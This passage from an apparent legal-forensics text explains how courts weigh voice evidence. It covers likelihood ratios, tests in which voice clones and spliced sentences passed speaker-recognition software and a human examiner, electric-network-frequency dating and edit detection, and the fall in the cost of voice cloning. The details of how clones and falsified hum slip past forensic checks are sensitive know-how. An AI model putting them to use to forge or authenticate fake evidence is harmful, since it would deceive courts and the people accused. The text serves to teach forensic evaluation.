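The numerator is the probability of this evidence if the father was speaking. The denominator is the probability of the same evidence if the speaker was somebody else from the relevant population, such as adult men with his accent. A ratio above 1 favors the father as the speaker, below 1 favors somebody else, and exactly 1 favors neither.

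An example using only pitch shows why both lines matter. Suppose the father's average pitch on different occasions centers on 110 hertz, with a standard deviation of 8, while the averages of men in general center on 120 hertz, with a standard deviation of 20. The voice on the message averages 114. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, that value is about 2.3 times as likely for the father as for a man picked at random, which is almost no evidence. If the father instead had an unusually deep voice averaging 80 hertz, and the message averaged 84, the gap would still be 4 hertz, but the ratio would rise to about 11 because few other men speak that low. Similarity counts for more when the shared feature is rare, as the Bell researchers suspected in 1944.

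A likelihood ratio is not the probability that the father is the speaker. To get that, a judge or jury must multiply the odds based on the other evidence by the ratio. If those odds are 1 to 1,000 that he is the speaker, a ratio of 1,000 raises them only to even. Reading "1,000 times more likely if it was him" as "1,000 to 1 that it was him" is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

### Testing under the conditions of the case

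The best automatic systems do very well on standard benchmarks. Researchers measure them by the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the system accepts wrong speakers as often as it rejects right ones. Yang and colleagues cite figures of 0.87% and 0.39% on a widely used collection of celebrity interviews. They warn against quoting such numbers in court because disputed recordings are seldom like the benchmark, which is also why Kersta's 99.65% misled people.

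The parents' recordings differ in almost every way that matters. The voicemail holds forty seconds of an angry man, compressed by telephone codecs, while the father's known speech may come from relaxed online videos shot with a good microphone. An examiner should therefore collect pairs of recordings with the same mismatch, some from one speaker and some from two, and run the system on them without adjusting it to fit the answers. She first checks whether the system separates the two kinds of pair, then whether it is calibrated, meaning its likelihood ratios have the right size. If she tests equal numbers of each kind, the pairs with ratios near 100 should include about a hundred same-speaker pairs for every different-speaker pair.

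Federal judges have had little chance to rule on such systems. In *United States v. Ahmed*, a terrorism prosecution in New York, the government offered an expert who had used an automatic system together with his own listening and measurements. The court held a long hearing in 2015, but the case ended in a plea before the judge ruled. Morrison, who had advised one of the defense teams, and Thompson object to mixing methods this way. If the expert makes the system's ratio part of his overall impression, his conclusion is again a personal judgment, and the system's tested error rate does not apply to it.

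Professional guidance leans toward likelihood ratios without requiring one method. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes adopted them in its 2015 guidelines, and its 2022 manual for examiners who compare voices by listening and measuring covers competence, validation and peer review. Australian and New Zealand guidance takes the same approach. In the United States, the official committee on speaker recognition published a guide in 2024 that describes the methods in use and promotes none of them. Under Chinese standards, examiners still report their conclusions in categories such as "towards identification". In a survey of 39 practitioners in 23 countries, published in 2019, 41% used automatic systems, always together with human analysis. A lawyer who receives a voice comparison report therefore has to ask which method produced it and how that method was tested by the report's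 author.

### When the alternative is a clone

Morrison and Thompson write that the two hypotheses in a likelihood ratio must cover all the possibilities at issue in the case. "The father" and "some other man" did so as long as every voice on a telephone came from a person speaking. The father can now offer a third explanation, that someone played a clone of his voice into the phone.

Suppose the comparison produces a score that occurs in 20% of comparisons when the father is the speaker and in 0.02% when the speaker is another man. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.0002 = 1,000, which an expert might fairly call strong support for the father being the speaker. Suppose also that good clones of the father produce the same score 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio for the father against a clone is then 0.20 / 0.20 = 1. The comparison strongly favors the father over another man speaking naturally,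 but it doesn't help decide between the father and a clone.

The father's denial covers both alternatives, another speaker and a clone, so the useful likelihood ratio compares the father as speaker with both combined. If c is the probability that the voice is a clone given that he did not speak, that ratio is 1 / ((1 − c)/1,000 + c).

| If the father did not speak, the chance that the voice is a clone | Likelihood ratio for the father |
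|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 100% | 1 |

Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of cloning halves the ratio. A voice examiner cannot determine c from the recording, because it depends on who had a motive, who had samples of the father's speech and who could have made the call. The judge or jury has to estimate c from the other evidence, and an expert who reports only the 1,000 has left it out. Some engineers now include cloning as a third possibility in their systems. For instance, *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) treats speaker verification as a choice among three classes rather than two.

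The assumption that a clone scores as well as the father's real voice is a simplification. A poor clone will score lower, which pushes the likelihood ratio for the father against the clone above 1. But a forger can generate fifty versions and keep the best.

### Clones that pass as the speaker

The closest test to real casework comes from the Czech Republic, where only three examiners did this work routinely. For *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) recruited two of them. One examined twenty recordings of four Czech public figures using the usual procedure, with software that reports a likelihood ratio. Some recordings were genuine, and others were clones made from about three minutes of speech with either an open-source tool from 2022 or a 2024 version of the commercial service ElevenLabs. The examiner compared each one with a separate genuine recording of the same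 person.

The four genuine recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. All four full clones from the older tool fell below 1, and the examiner flagged every one as possibly synthetic. The four from ElevenLabs received 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002. The examiner flagged the last two but not the first two, whose ratios fall within the range of the genuine recordings. The clone that scored 32.7 passed even though its average pitch was 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the reference recording.

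A test with four speakers and one examiner can't show how often this happens in practice. The test also favored the examiner in some ways, because the examiner knew that the set included fakes, had been told to consider that possibility, and worked from full-bandwidth recordings instead of telephone audio. The commercial clones were also two years old by the time the results appeared.

Replacing a single sentence in a genuine recording worked even better. All four ElevenLabs recordings of this kind received ratios between 6.6 and 85.7, because the software scores the recording as a whole and three of the four sentences in each really were the speaker's. The examiner flagged only one of the four recordings. Someone could exploit the same weakness by inserting a threat into a genuine voicemail, although a copy from the carrier's server would expose the edit.

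Larger tests of speaker-recognition software, without an examiner, point the same way. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned fifty Mandarin speakers with three open-source tools. They tested the clones on a standard verification system set to accept the wrong person only once in 10,000 attempts. It accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the clones, depending on the tool, so a clone was at least 4,000 times as likely as a stranger to be accepted. Each clone used twenty minutes of the target's speech, which is more than many forgers would have, though the father's videos run to hours.

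A single sentence of recorded speech can be enough to make a clone that scores well on speaker verification. For *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025), researchers cloned their participants' voices under four conditions, one of which used a single reference sentence, and every clone scored above 0.70 on a speaker-verification model. They used the score to confirm that the clones were good enough for their experiment, not to attack the model. If the people who make clones judge them by the same measure that examiners use to compare voices, better cloning will keep producing higher scores.

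Speaker recognition can also match a clone to the wrong person. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), researchers cloned the voices of professional voice actors and tested which actor each clone most resembled. With a common off-the-shelf model, 12 to 19% of the clones matched the wrong actor closely enough to pass the match threshold. An investigator who uses speaker recognition to identify the voice a forger copied may therefore accuse or alert somebody with no connection to the case.

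Malinka and colleagues recommend that laboratories report separate conclusions on whose voice it is and whether a human produced it, and call the second inconclusive unless they have validated a test for synthetic speech on material like the recording in the case. In the parents' dispute, the value of the first conclusion depends on what the father says happened. If he says a cousin was speaking, a ratio of 1,000 is powerful evidence against him. If he says the voice is a clone, the mother's expert has answered a question that is not in dispute, and his lawyer can object under Rule 702 that the testimony will not help the court.

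A very low ratio would help the father on either account, because such a result would be surprising if he had left the message himself. The mother's expert would then have to show that anger and a bad telephone line could have made him sound so unlike his videos.

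## Dating a recording by the hum of the power grid, from the late 1990s

Neither a witness who knows the father's voice nor a likelihood ratio can show when he spoke. Examiners usually date a recording from testimony, business records or metadata. Electric network frequency (ENF) analysis is a separate check. Many recordings contain a faint hum from the mains electricity supply, nominally at 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency varies by a few hundredths of a hertz, in a pattern that changes from hour to hour. An examiner who recovers this pattern from a recording can look for a match in a log of the grid's frequency.

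Catalin Grigoras, a Romanian forensic examiner, developed the method around the turn of the century and first published it in 2003. Digital recordings seldom carry marks like those on the Watergate tape, so his *Digital Audio Recordings Analysis* proposed looking for mains hum instead.

Digital recording also made the method practical. A tape running 0.1% slow lowers a 60 hertz hum to 59.94 hertz, an error larger than the usual drift of the grid. In *Met lab claims 'biggest breakthrough since Watergate'* (The Register, 2010), Alan Cooper, who led the work at London's Metropolitan Police, said that cassettes kept time too poorly to yield reliable data, but that even cheap digital recorders were good enough.

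### Why the frequency drifts

Power stations generate alternating current by spinning large machines, and the frequency of the current follows their speed. Demand for electricity changes whenever someone switches on a light, and the grid has to meet it at once. Turbines take time to respond, so in the meantime the extra energy comes out of the rotation of the generators, which slow down slightly. When demand falls, they speed up. Baksteen (2015), in *The Electrical Network Frequency Criterion*, gives an approximate equation for a single generator, which also works for a whole grid:

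df/dt = f₀ / (2H) × (power supplied − power demanded)

Here f₀ is the nominal frequency and H is the energy stored in the rotation at normal speed. Suppose the generators of a 60 hertz grid store 2,000 gigajoules, and a power station producing one gigawatt fails. The frequency then starts to fall at 60 / 4,000 × 1 = 0.015 hertz per second, until other stations make up the shortfall. In Europe, automatic controls begin to act once the frequency is more than 0.02 hertz from its nominal value.

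Millions of people switching things on and off make the drift hard to predict, but it isn't completely random. Baksteen plotted four months of European data and found that the frequency rose sharply at six every morning, when operators speed up the generators to prepare for people waking, then fell below 50 hertz within the hour. Because of such daily patterns, SWGDE's *Electric Network Frequency Discussion Paper* warns that a recording made at noon may too easily match grid data from noon on other days.

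The drift is the same across a grid because its generators are electrically locked together and turn in step, so a change in demand in one city changes the speed of them all. Grigoras recorded the supply in three cities at the same time and found the same values in each. The agreement is not perfect because changes take time to travel along power lines, as Garg, Hajj-Ahmad and Wu (2013) describe in *Geo-location Estimation from Electrical Network Frequency Signals*. Researchers have used these delays to locate large disturbances on the eastern US grid to within about 100 miles, but only with clean measurements from dedicated instruments. Baksteen concluded that locating a recording this way was possible in principle but would seldom be useful.

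Mainland Britain has a single grid, so a log of its frequency kept in London can be used to date a recording made in Glasgow. The continental United States has three grids, joined only by direct-current links that do not transmit the frequency. An American examiner who doesn't know where a recording was made therefore needs logs from all three.

### How the hum gets into a recording

A recorder plugged into the wall picks up the hum through its power supply, which never smooths the current perfectly. A battery-powered device can pick it up from the magnetic fields around nearby wiring, or its microphone can capture the buzz of a refrigerator or transformer, usually at twice the mains frequency. A phone used in a park may record no hum, and SWGDE cautions examiners not to assume that a recording contains detectable hum.

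Phones sometimes record enough of the hum to date a recording. In *Time-of-recording estimation for audio recordings* (2017), a research team in Singapore presented a way for software to compare two drift patterns much as a person would by eye. On 187 half-hour recordings made around the city with various mobile phones, it beat earlier measures of similarity by a wide margin.

The parents' voicemail is a much worse candidate. Any hum in it would come from wherever the caller was standing and would have to survive the telephone system. Traditional telephone lines carry roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, which excludes hum at 60 and 120 hertz. Mobile codecs commonly filter out the lowest frequencies before they compress the speech. Weak traces may survive at higher multiples of 60 hertz, but the man's shouting could mask them.

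### From a sound file to a frequency curve

Suppose instead that the mother had left her phone recording on the kitchen table for ten minutes during an argument. At 44,100 samples a second, the file holds about 26 million samples, far more than the examiner needs to study a 60 hertz tone. She first reduces it to 1,000 samples a second, which Baksteen found was enough to avoid losing accuracy. She then applies a band-pass filter, which keeps only the sound between about 59.5 and 60.5 hertz. This removes speech and most other noise, but not the sound of a motor turning at the same rate as the mains.

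Next she cuts the filtered signal into overlapping slices and finds the strongest frequency in each, using the short-time Fourier transform:

X(m, k) = Σₙ x[n] · w[n − m] · e^(−2πikn/N)

In this formula, x[n] is the signal, w is a window that equals 1 inside the slice starting at sample m and 0 outside it, and N is the number of samples in a slice. For each k, the sum compares the slice with a pure tone at one of a series of evenly spaced frequencies, and it is large when the slice contains that tone. The spacing between frequencies is one divided by the length of the slice in seconds, so a 16-second slice gives steps of 1/16 = 0.0625 hertz.

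Those steps are too coarse. A frequency that stays within 0.02 hertz of 60 varies by at most 0.04 hertz, less than one step, so the strongest tone would be 60.0000 in every slice and the curve would be flat. Longer slices would give finer steps but blur changes within each slice.

Interpolation gets around this. A real hum at 60.01 hertz falls between two steps and therefore raises both of them, the nearer one more. The examiner takes the heights of the tallest step (b) and its neighbors below (a) and above (c), draws a parabola through the three points, and reads off its peak. The peak lies p steps from the tallest one, where

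p = ½ (a − c) / (a − 2b + c)

If the heights are 0.40, 0.99 and 0.61, then p = ½ × (−0.21) / (−0.97) = 0.11. Multiplying by 0.0625 gives 0.007, so the estimate for that slice is 60.007 hertz. The window then moves forward one second and the calculation is repeated. Ten minutes of sound yield 585 estimates, which form the curve that the examiner compares with the log.

### Matching the curve to the log

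The examiner slides the curve along the log and, at each position, measures how badly the two disagree. The usual measure is the mean squared error:

E(k) = (1/L) Σₙ (f[n] − r[n + k])²

L is the number of estimates in the curve f, r is the log, and k is the starting position in the log. The best match is the k with the smallest error. Suppose four successive estimates are 3, 5, 8 and 6 thousandths of a hertz above 60. One stretch of the log contains 4, 5, 7 and 6, so the differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the mean squared error is 0.5. Another contains −2, 1, 9 and 12, which gives an error of 19.5, so the first stretch is a much better match.

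A year-long log with one value per second has about 31.5 million possible starting positions. Comparing 585 estimates at each position takes about 18 billion subtractions, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

If the recorder's clock runs fast or slow by 50 parts per million, every frequency estimate shifts by 0.003 hertz, and the true time of recording may no longer have the smallest error. Many examiners therefore use the correlation coefficient, which subtracts the average from each curve and compares only their shapes. Garg, Varna and Wu (2011) recommend it for this reason in *"Seeing" ENF*, as do Huijbregtse and Geradts (2009) in *Using the ENF criterion for determining the time of recording*, a Netherlands Forensic Institute study of recordings shorter than ten minutes. Subtracting the average can make short recordings harder to date, because the average is part of the little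 information they hold, and without it gentle rises in frequency look much alike.

### Why ten minutes is enough and forty seconds is not

The 25 estimates from a forty-second recording overlap so heavily that they amount to only two and a half separate 16-second slices, while ten minutes contain 37 and a half. If each separate slice rules out two-thirds of the remaining moments, two and a half slices leave about 6% of a year's 31.5 million starting positions, or two million candidates. After 37 and a half slices, the expected number of false candidates is far below one billionth. Real drift rules out fewer moments than this, since the frequency in one slice is usually close to the frequency in the last, but the difference between the two recording lengths is large enough to remain after allowing for that.

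Examiners had long treated ten minutes as the minimum without much evidence for that number. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, using about three years of measurements from the Central China Grid. They repeatedly took a random piece of the log, added noise, and counted how often a search placed it within ten seconds of its true position. The results below are for noise about 300 times as powerful as the hum, a signal-to-noise ratio of −25 decibels.

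| Length of recording | Stretch of log searched | Placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 70% |
| 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 20% |
| 1 minute | 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 minutes | up to 3 weeks | about 90% |
| 8 minutes | 5½ days | 100% |
| 32 minutes | 23 days | 100% |

Four out of five thirty-second clips were placed wrongly, even though the search covered only fifty minutes. Guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time, so even a short clip carries some information. Noise mattered more than anything else. When it was 1,000 times as powerful as the hum, no recording could be matched, however long. Even one-minute clips could be matched reliably when the hum was ten times as powerful as the noise, but few recordings of speech have so little noise.

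These figures are close to a best case. The clips came from the same log that the program searched, so the correct answer was always there, and the clips had no clock errors, compression, or noise such as a slamming door. In casework the correct answer may be missing from the log, because the recording comes from another grid or from a day when the logger was switched off. A search for the smallest error still produces a best match, so SWGDE wants examiners to allow for the possibility that the right answer is absent. *Determination of Time of Recording With Electric Network Frequency (ENF)*, another 2009 paper by the two Dutch researchers, took a step toward this. It measured how alike unrelated stretches of an eighteen-month log usually are, so that an examiner could judge whether a match was better than coincidence.

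Claims that a given length of hum is unique deserve the same caution. Baksteen compared a million random pairs of five-minute stretches, found none that were nearly identical, and concluded that a match would be unique. But the log covered 122 days at one value every four seconds, so a single search of it involves about 2.6 million comparisons, more than the million in the test.

A court often needs to check a claimed time rather than search a whole year. If the mother says that the kitchen argument took place at 8:15 on a particular Tuesday, the examiner need only compare the recording with that stretch of the log. A clear hum that does not match is strong evidence against her claim, provided that the house was on the grid and the logger was working. A hum that matches is stronger evidence for her claim when fewer other moments would match equally well. With the assumptions above, 6% of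 all moments would fit a forty-second clip as well as the right one did, so the likelihood ratio would be about 16. For ten minutes of clear hum, it would be enormous.

### What a cut looks like

The hum is a continuous wave, and an edit interrupts it. Suppose somebody deletes 1.21 seconds from a recording with a steady 60 hertz hum. The deleted piece contained 72.6 cycles, so the wave resumes 0.6 of a cycle, or 216 degrees, away from where it should be. Nobody would hear the jump, but an examiner who plots the wave's phase, its position within the cycle, would see a step in an otherwise smooth line.

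Checking the phase needs no log, so it works for recordings that nobody can date. An unbroken phase doesn't rule out editing, because about one cut in eighteen would by chance leave a jump of less than ten degrees, which noise can easily hide. A jump may also have an innocent cause, such as someone pausing the recording or the recorder briefly failing to save data.

Comparing a recording with the log also reveals longer deletions. If the first twelve minutes match the log starting at 2:00 p.m. and the rest matches it starting at 2:19, seven minutes are missing. If the rest matches a different day, somebody has joined two recordings.

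Grigoras used both kinds of evidence in one of his early cases. Someone had secretly recorded a conversation of more than three hours, using a microphone in an office and a notebook computer. The man who had been recorded said that the file had been altered and that its date was wrong. Grigoras asked the electricity company about power cuts and checked whether the building had its own generator. The hum matched the date the man gave, not the one given by the person who made the recording. It also contained more than ten large breaks. Grigoras then asked the man to mark on a transcript where words were missing, and the breaks coincided with some of the more than twenty places he marked. His marks alone would prove little, since he had an interest in the answer and chose so many places. The date is better evidence, because he could not have influenced the grid's log.

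Some researchers now train software to find breaks in the hum. *Detection of Audio Tampering Based on Electric Network Frequency Signal* describes a collection of Chinese speech recordings, some of them edited in common ways, and three kinds of classifier trained to tell the edited files from the others. A classifier tested on simulated edits may do worse on edits made by someone trying to avoid detection.

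### The police log and the London trials

In 2005 the Metropolitan Police began logging the frequency of the British grid every one and a half seconds at a laboratory in south London. By 2010 the log held about 100 million values. *The Electric Network Frequency (ENF) as an Aid to Authenticating Forensic Digital Audio Recordings* reports that Cooper and the laboratory also automated the matching of recordings to the log.

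In early 2010, the method helped win a murder conviction. The defense had suggested that a witness faked a recording to incriminate the accused, and prosecutors used the hum to show it was authentic. The investigating police force would not name the defendant to The Register. By then, the laboratory had used electric network frequency (ENF) analysis in only about five cases.

The best-known case reached Croydon Crown Court, in south London, in 2012. Undercover police officers had recorded an arms deal, and the defense claimed that the police had strung separate recordings together. According to GMA Network's *Hum from mains electricity helps UK crimefighters*, Cooper testified that the recordings contained good-quality hum that matched the dates and times the police had given. Heart's *Three Jailed For Supplying Guns* (2012) reports that Hume Bent, Carlos Moncrieffe and Christopher McKenzie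 received a total of 33 years for conspiracy to supply firearms and ammunition. Moncrieffe and McKenzie had pleaded guilty to the ammunition charge.

The method suited the case because the police claimed exact recording times, so Cooper had only to check those times, and the hum was strong. The hum also provided evidence beyond the chain of custody, which could not have settled the dispute because the defense accused the people who kept the records. However, the log belonged to the police force whose honesty was in question. A private laboratory, JP French Associates, had kept its own log for several years, which a suspicious defendant could check instead. SWGDE raises the same problem and suggests that a neutral body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could maintain an American log.

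No reported American decision appears to address whether ENF evidence is admissible, so an expert who offered it in federal court would have to satisfy Rule 702 without a precedent. The SWGDE paper, first approved in 2009 and last revised in substance in 2010, would not help much. It calls the method promising but lists research that laboratories should finish before using it in casework, including blind tests on recordings whose dates are known. Hua and colleagues have since reported some error rates, but for simulated noise on a Chinese grid. SWGDE does list logs kept by Virginia Tech that go back to 2004 for the eastern and western grids and to 2005 for Texas, with some gaps.

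### Hum and synthetic speech

A missing 60-hertz hum is weak evidence by itself that a voice was cloned, because many genuine recordings lack the hum just as computer-generated speech does. Suppose that 95% of cloned files have no detectable hum, and that 80% of genuine recordings made on battery-powered phones and compressed by a messaging app have none either. A missing hum is then only 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.2 times as likely in a clone as in a genuine recording. If the file is said to come from a recorder plugged into the wall, where perhaps 5% of genuine recordings lack hum, a missing hum would be 19 times as likely in a clone. The examiner therefore has to know what kind of device supposedly made the recording, and ideally to test that model.

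Deciding whether a recording contains mains hum takes care. The extraction steps always produce a strongest frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 hertz, even from random noise, and a curve drawn from noise will match some part of a long log fairly well. *Detection of Electric Network Frequency in Audio Using Multi-HCNet*, published in June 2025, treats this as a separate problem and uses a neural network to decide whether hum is present.

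A hum that matches the log does not prove that the speech is genuine, either. If someone plays a cloned voice aloud in a room and records it there, the new file contains the real hum of that room at that moment. The match then correctly dates the new recording, but not the speech in it. SWGDE also recognized in 2009 that somebody could falsify the hum itself. It asked whether access to the logs should be restricted, but doubted that this would achieve much, since anyone can measure the supply at home.

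Replaying an old recording into another recorder can leave two hums in the new file, one from each occasion. If someone had recorded the father's quarrel with his brother and replayed it this way, a weak second hum from three years earlier would be good evidence that the words were old. Separating the two hums is difficult, and SWGDE says examiners still need methods for doing it. A cloned voice played into a recorder leaves only one hum, because there was no earlier recording of those words.

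The method is more useful for detecting a cloned sentence inserted into a genuine recording, the kind of edit that got past the speaker-recognition software in the Czech test. The phase of the hum can reveal the edit, because the new sentence has either no hum or hum that is out of step with the audio around it. If the mother's ten-minute kitchen recording has a strong hum that runs unbroken through the threat, the father would struggle to claim that she pasted one sentence into a real argument. He could still say that the whole recording was a clone played aloud, but she would then have needed to clone ten minutes of two people interrupting each other.

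Video can provide a further check because fluorescent lights flicker at twice the mains frequency. Garg, Varna and Wu showed that a camera can capture enough of this flicker to recover the drift in the mains frequency. In their first test, they ran a light sensor for 50 minutes alongside a separate recording of the power supply that started 15 seconds late. Matching the two signals gave an estimated delay of about 16 seconds. If a camera captured picture and sound together, the drift in both should agree. A soundtrack recorded or generated elsewhere and added later would not match the picture.

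Engineers have also proposed comparing hum to detect deepfakes in live audio and video feeds. The operator of a security camera knows which grid it is on and can measure the supply as the camera records, so a feed with old hum or none would be immediately noticeable. *Multimedia Forensics and Security Using Electric Network Frequency (ENF) Signal Analysis* (2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, applies ENF more broadly to recordings that have become easier to manipulate. Results from live feeds do not apply directly to most court evidence, because courts usually receive a file long after the event, from a device nobody monitored.

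For the voicemail itself, the carriers' records of the call are a better clock than any hum that survived the telephone network.

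## Voice cloning becomes cheap, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, a father who told a family court that a computer had imitated his voice would have sounded desperate, because building a convincing synthetic voice took many hours of studio recordings and a research laboratory's equipment. In 2026, a forger can clone his voice with free software and a few seconds of his speech. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) dates the first methods for making one speaker sound like another to some 65 years before today's deepfakes.

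### How a clone is made

Cloning software has to capture what is distinctive about a voice, determine how that voice would sound saying new words, and turn the result into audio. In 2018, Google researchers published a design that used a separate neural network for each step.

The first network, the speaker encoder, reduces a sample of the target's speech to an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that voice-comparison software uses. Google's embedding had 256 numbers. Its team trained the encoder to tell thousands of speakers apart, then reused it for cloning. Clones score so well on speaker recognition partly because cloning software builds the voice from much the same measurements that the examiner's software checks.

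Software usually compares two embeddings, a and b, by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. If each embedding had only two numbers, and the father's real voice were (3, 4), a clone at (4, 4) would score 28 / (5 × 5.66) = 0.99, and a stranger at (4, −3) would score 0.

The second network turns text into a spectrogram, the kind of picture that voiceprint examiners used to compare by eye. It predicts one narrow slice at a time, based on the text, the previous slices and the embedding. Google's system described each slice with 80 numbers and began a new one every 12.5 milliseconds, so a forty-second message took 3,200 slices. The sample can be short because the network has already learned from many other people how English sounds in general, and the sample only has to supply what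 sets the target's voice apart.

A spectrogram shows how strong each frequency is but leaves out the exact position of the waves, so nobody can play it directly. The third network, the vocoder, fills in that detail. Google used WaveNet, which its sister company DeepMind had introduced in 2016. WaveNet builds the sound one sample at a time, choosing each from a probability that depends on the samples before it:

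p(x₁, …, x_T) = Πₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, h)

Here xₜ is the sample at time t, and h is the description of what to say and in whose voice. At 16,000 samples a second, forty seconds of speech takes 640,000 predictions. The first version was far too slow for ordinary use, but later vocoders generate speech faster than it plays back.

Many newer systems replace the spectrogram with codes from a codec, a neural network that compresses sound much as phone software compresses calls. Microsoft's VALL-E, published in January 2023, represents each second of sound as 600 codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. It predicts codes the way the language models behind chatbots predict the next word. Given a text and the codes for a three-second sample of someone's voice, it predicts the codes that would follow if that person went on to read the text aloud. The codec's decoder then turns the predicted codes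 into sound.

Because a system of this kind continues a recording, it tends to reproduce the room, the quality of the line and the speaker's mood along with the voice. Microsoft's researchers presented this as an advantage. But a forger who starts from an old, angry voicemail can get a clone that also sounds like an angry voicemail, so the right background noise is weak evidence that a recording is authentic.

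In voice conversion, the decoder works from another person's recording instead of from text, as *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains.

### From hours of speech to three seconds

DeepMind trained WaveNet's English voice on 24.6 hours of speech from one professional speaker. In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated a program called VoCo that needed about twenty minutes of speech, but never put it on sale. Google's 2018 system needed only a few seconds, although listeners found the resemblance only moderate for speakers who were not in its training data. A Belgian student put a free version of Google's system online in 2019.

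Samples stayed about that short, but the clones sounded more like the speaker and the tools became easier to get. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* describes 2023 as the year of dramatic breakthroughs, including cheap commercial services. The best-known fake phone call so far was made with one of these services, ElevenLabs. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a forty-second automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. According to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), a political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the audio on a platform that offers instant cloning from $5 a month.

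| Year | System | Speech needed from the target | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | WaveNet | 24.6 hours | DeepMind's researchers |
| 2018 | Google's three-network system | A few seconds, for a moderate likeness | Google's researchers, then anyone able to run the 2019 copy |
| 2023 | VALL-E | 3 seconds | Microsoft's researchers |
| 2024 | ElevenLabs Instant Voice Cloning | One or two short recordings | Anyone, from $5 a month |
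| 2026 | Qwen3-TTS, from the Chinese company Alibaba | 3 seconds | Anyone, as a free download |

Three seconds of recorded speech is enough to clone a voice, though a longer and cleaner sample generally gives a better copy. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* repeats the popular claim that three seconds is enough for an 85% match to the original voice. Lawyers should not rely on this figure, because a percentage match depends entirely on the model that computes the similarity and doesn't indicate how many people would believe the clone.

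The move to free downloads also leaves investigators with less to find. A commercial service has account and payment records, and usually a log of what the customer generated, and a court can order the company to produce them. A model running on the forger's own computer leaves traces only on that computer, which the forger can wipe.

### What listeners can hear

Barrington and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether people notice when a voice is cloned. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers, each from only two of the speaker's recorded answers. The clips averaged just over five seconds.

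In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be synthetic. When both clips were genuine recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one was a clone, the median listener answered "same" 83.3% of the time. For pairs of different people whom software had chosen for their similar voices, the figure was 11.1%, so listeners were not just answering "same" to every pair.

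Treating those medians as probabilities gives a rough likelihood ratio for an ordinary person's opinion about a voice. A listener is about nine times (100 / 11.1) as likely to answer "same" when the speaker is the same person as when he is a similar-sounding stranger, but only 1.2 times (100 / 83.3) as likely as when the voice is a clone. A listener's recognition, like an expert's ratio, therefore does little to rule out a clone.

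In the second experiment, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and classified each as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the genuine voices and 60.8% of the clones. About a fifth of them did no better than guessing on the clones. Because listeners mistook clones for real voices 39.2% of the time, they were 1.7 times (67.4 / 39.2) as likely to call a genuine clip real as to call a clone real. A juror who initially thought the voicemail was equally likely to be genuine or cloned, and then judged by ear that it was genuine, should be only about 63% confident in that judgment.

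Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less ability to tell the two apart. In October 2024 they played fifty British listeners forty human voices and a clone of each, made with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of speech. The listeners called 62% of the human voices human, and 58% of the clones. A common measure of how well people separate two things is d′ ("d-prime"):

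d′ = z(share of human voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For these figures, d′ is 0.305 − 0.202, or about 0.10. A d′ of zero means that listeners cannot tell human voices from clones. A listener who judged 98% of human voices and 2% of clones to be human would score about 4.

| Experiment | Listeners | Genuine voices called human | Clones called human |
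|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 67.4% | 39.2% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones mixed with invented voices | 50 | 72% | 70% |

Several differences may explain the gap between the two teams' results. Lavan's team made its clones from far more speech. It also regenerated any clone with an audible fault, as a careful forger would, and removed breaths and background noise from the human recordings as well, which eliminated cues listeners might use. Barrington's clips included unscripted answers, and her listeners did better on those and on longer clips. Forty seconds of natural, angry speech should therefore be easier to judge than one sentence read aloud. A telephone line reduces that advantage, though neither team tested one.

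Studies of older tools had found people somewhat better at telling synthetic voices from real ones. Barrington and colleagues cite three, with accuracies of 70%, 73% and 80%, but none used the best commercial cloning of its day. More recent work, such as the 2026 experiment by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, has not restored confidence in listeners' ability to do so.

In a separate experiment, Lavan's team mixed the same forty human voices with voices that the software had invented, which imitated nobody and sounded less natural. Listeners judged 81% of the human voices to be human, compared with 62% when a different group heard the same recordings alongside good clones. The researchers suspected that hearing convincing clones made people second-guess real voices. When they put all three kinds of voice into one experiment, the figure was 72%. This is a laboratory example of the liar's dividend,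 and it suggests that a lawyer who plays the jury a few good clones may make jurors doubt a voicemail that the father really left.

None of these listeners knew the voices. The mother lived with the father for years, so she may notice a wrong word or an odd rhythm that a stranger would miss. She may also be more likely to believe a threatening message is from him because she already expects threats from him. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger. But they undercut the common-sense inference from "I know that voice" to "he said it", which the rule on identification by a familiar witness relies on.

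### The principal's voice at Pikesville High School

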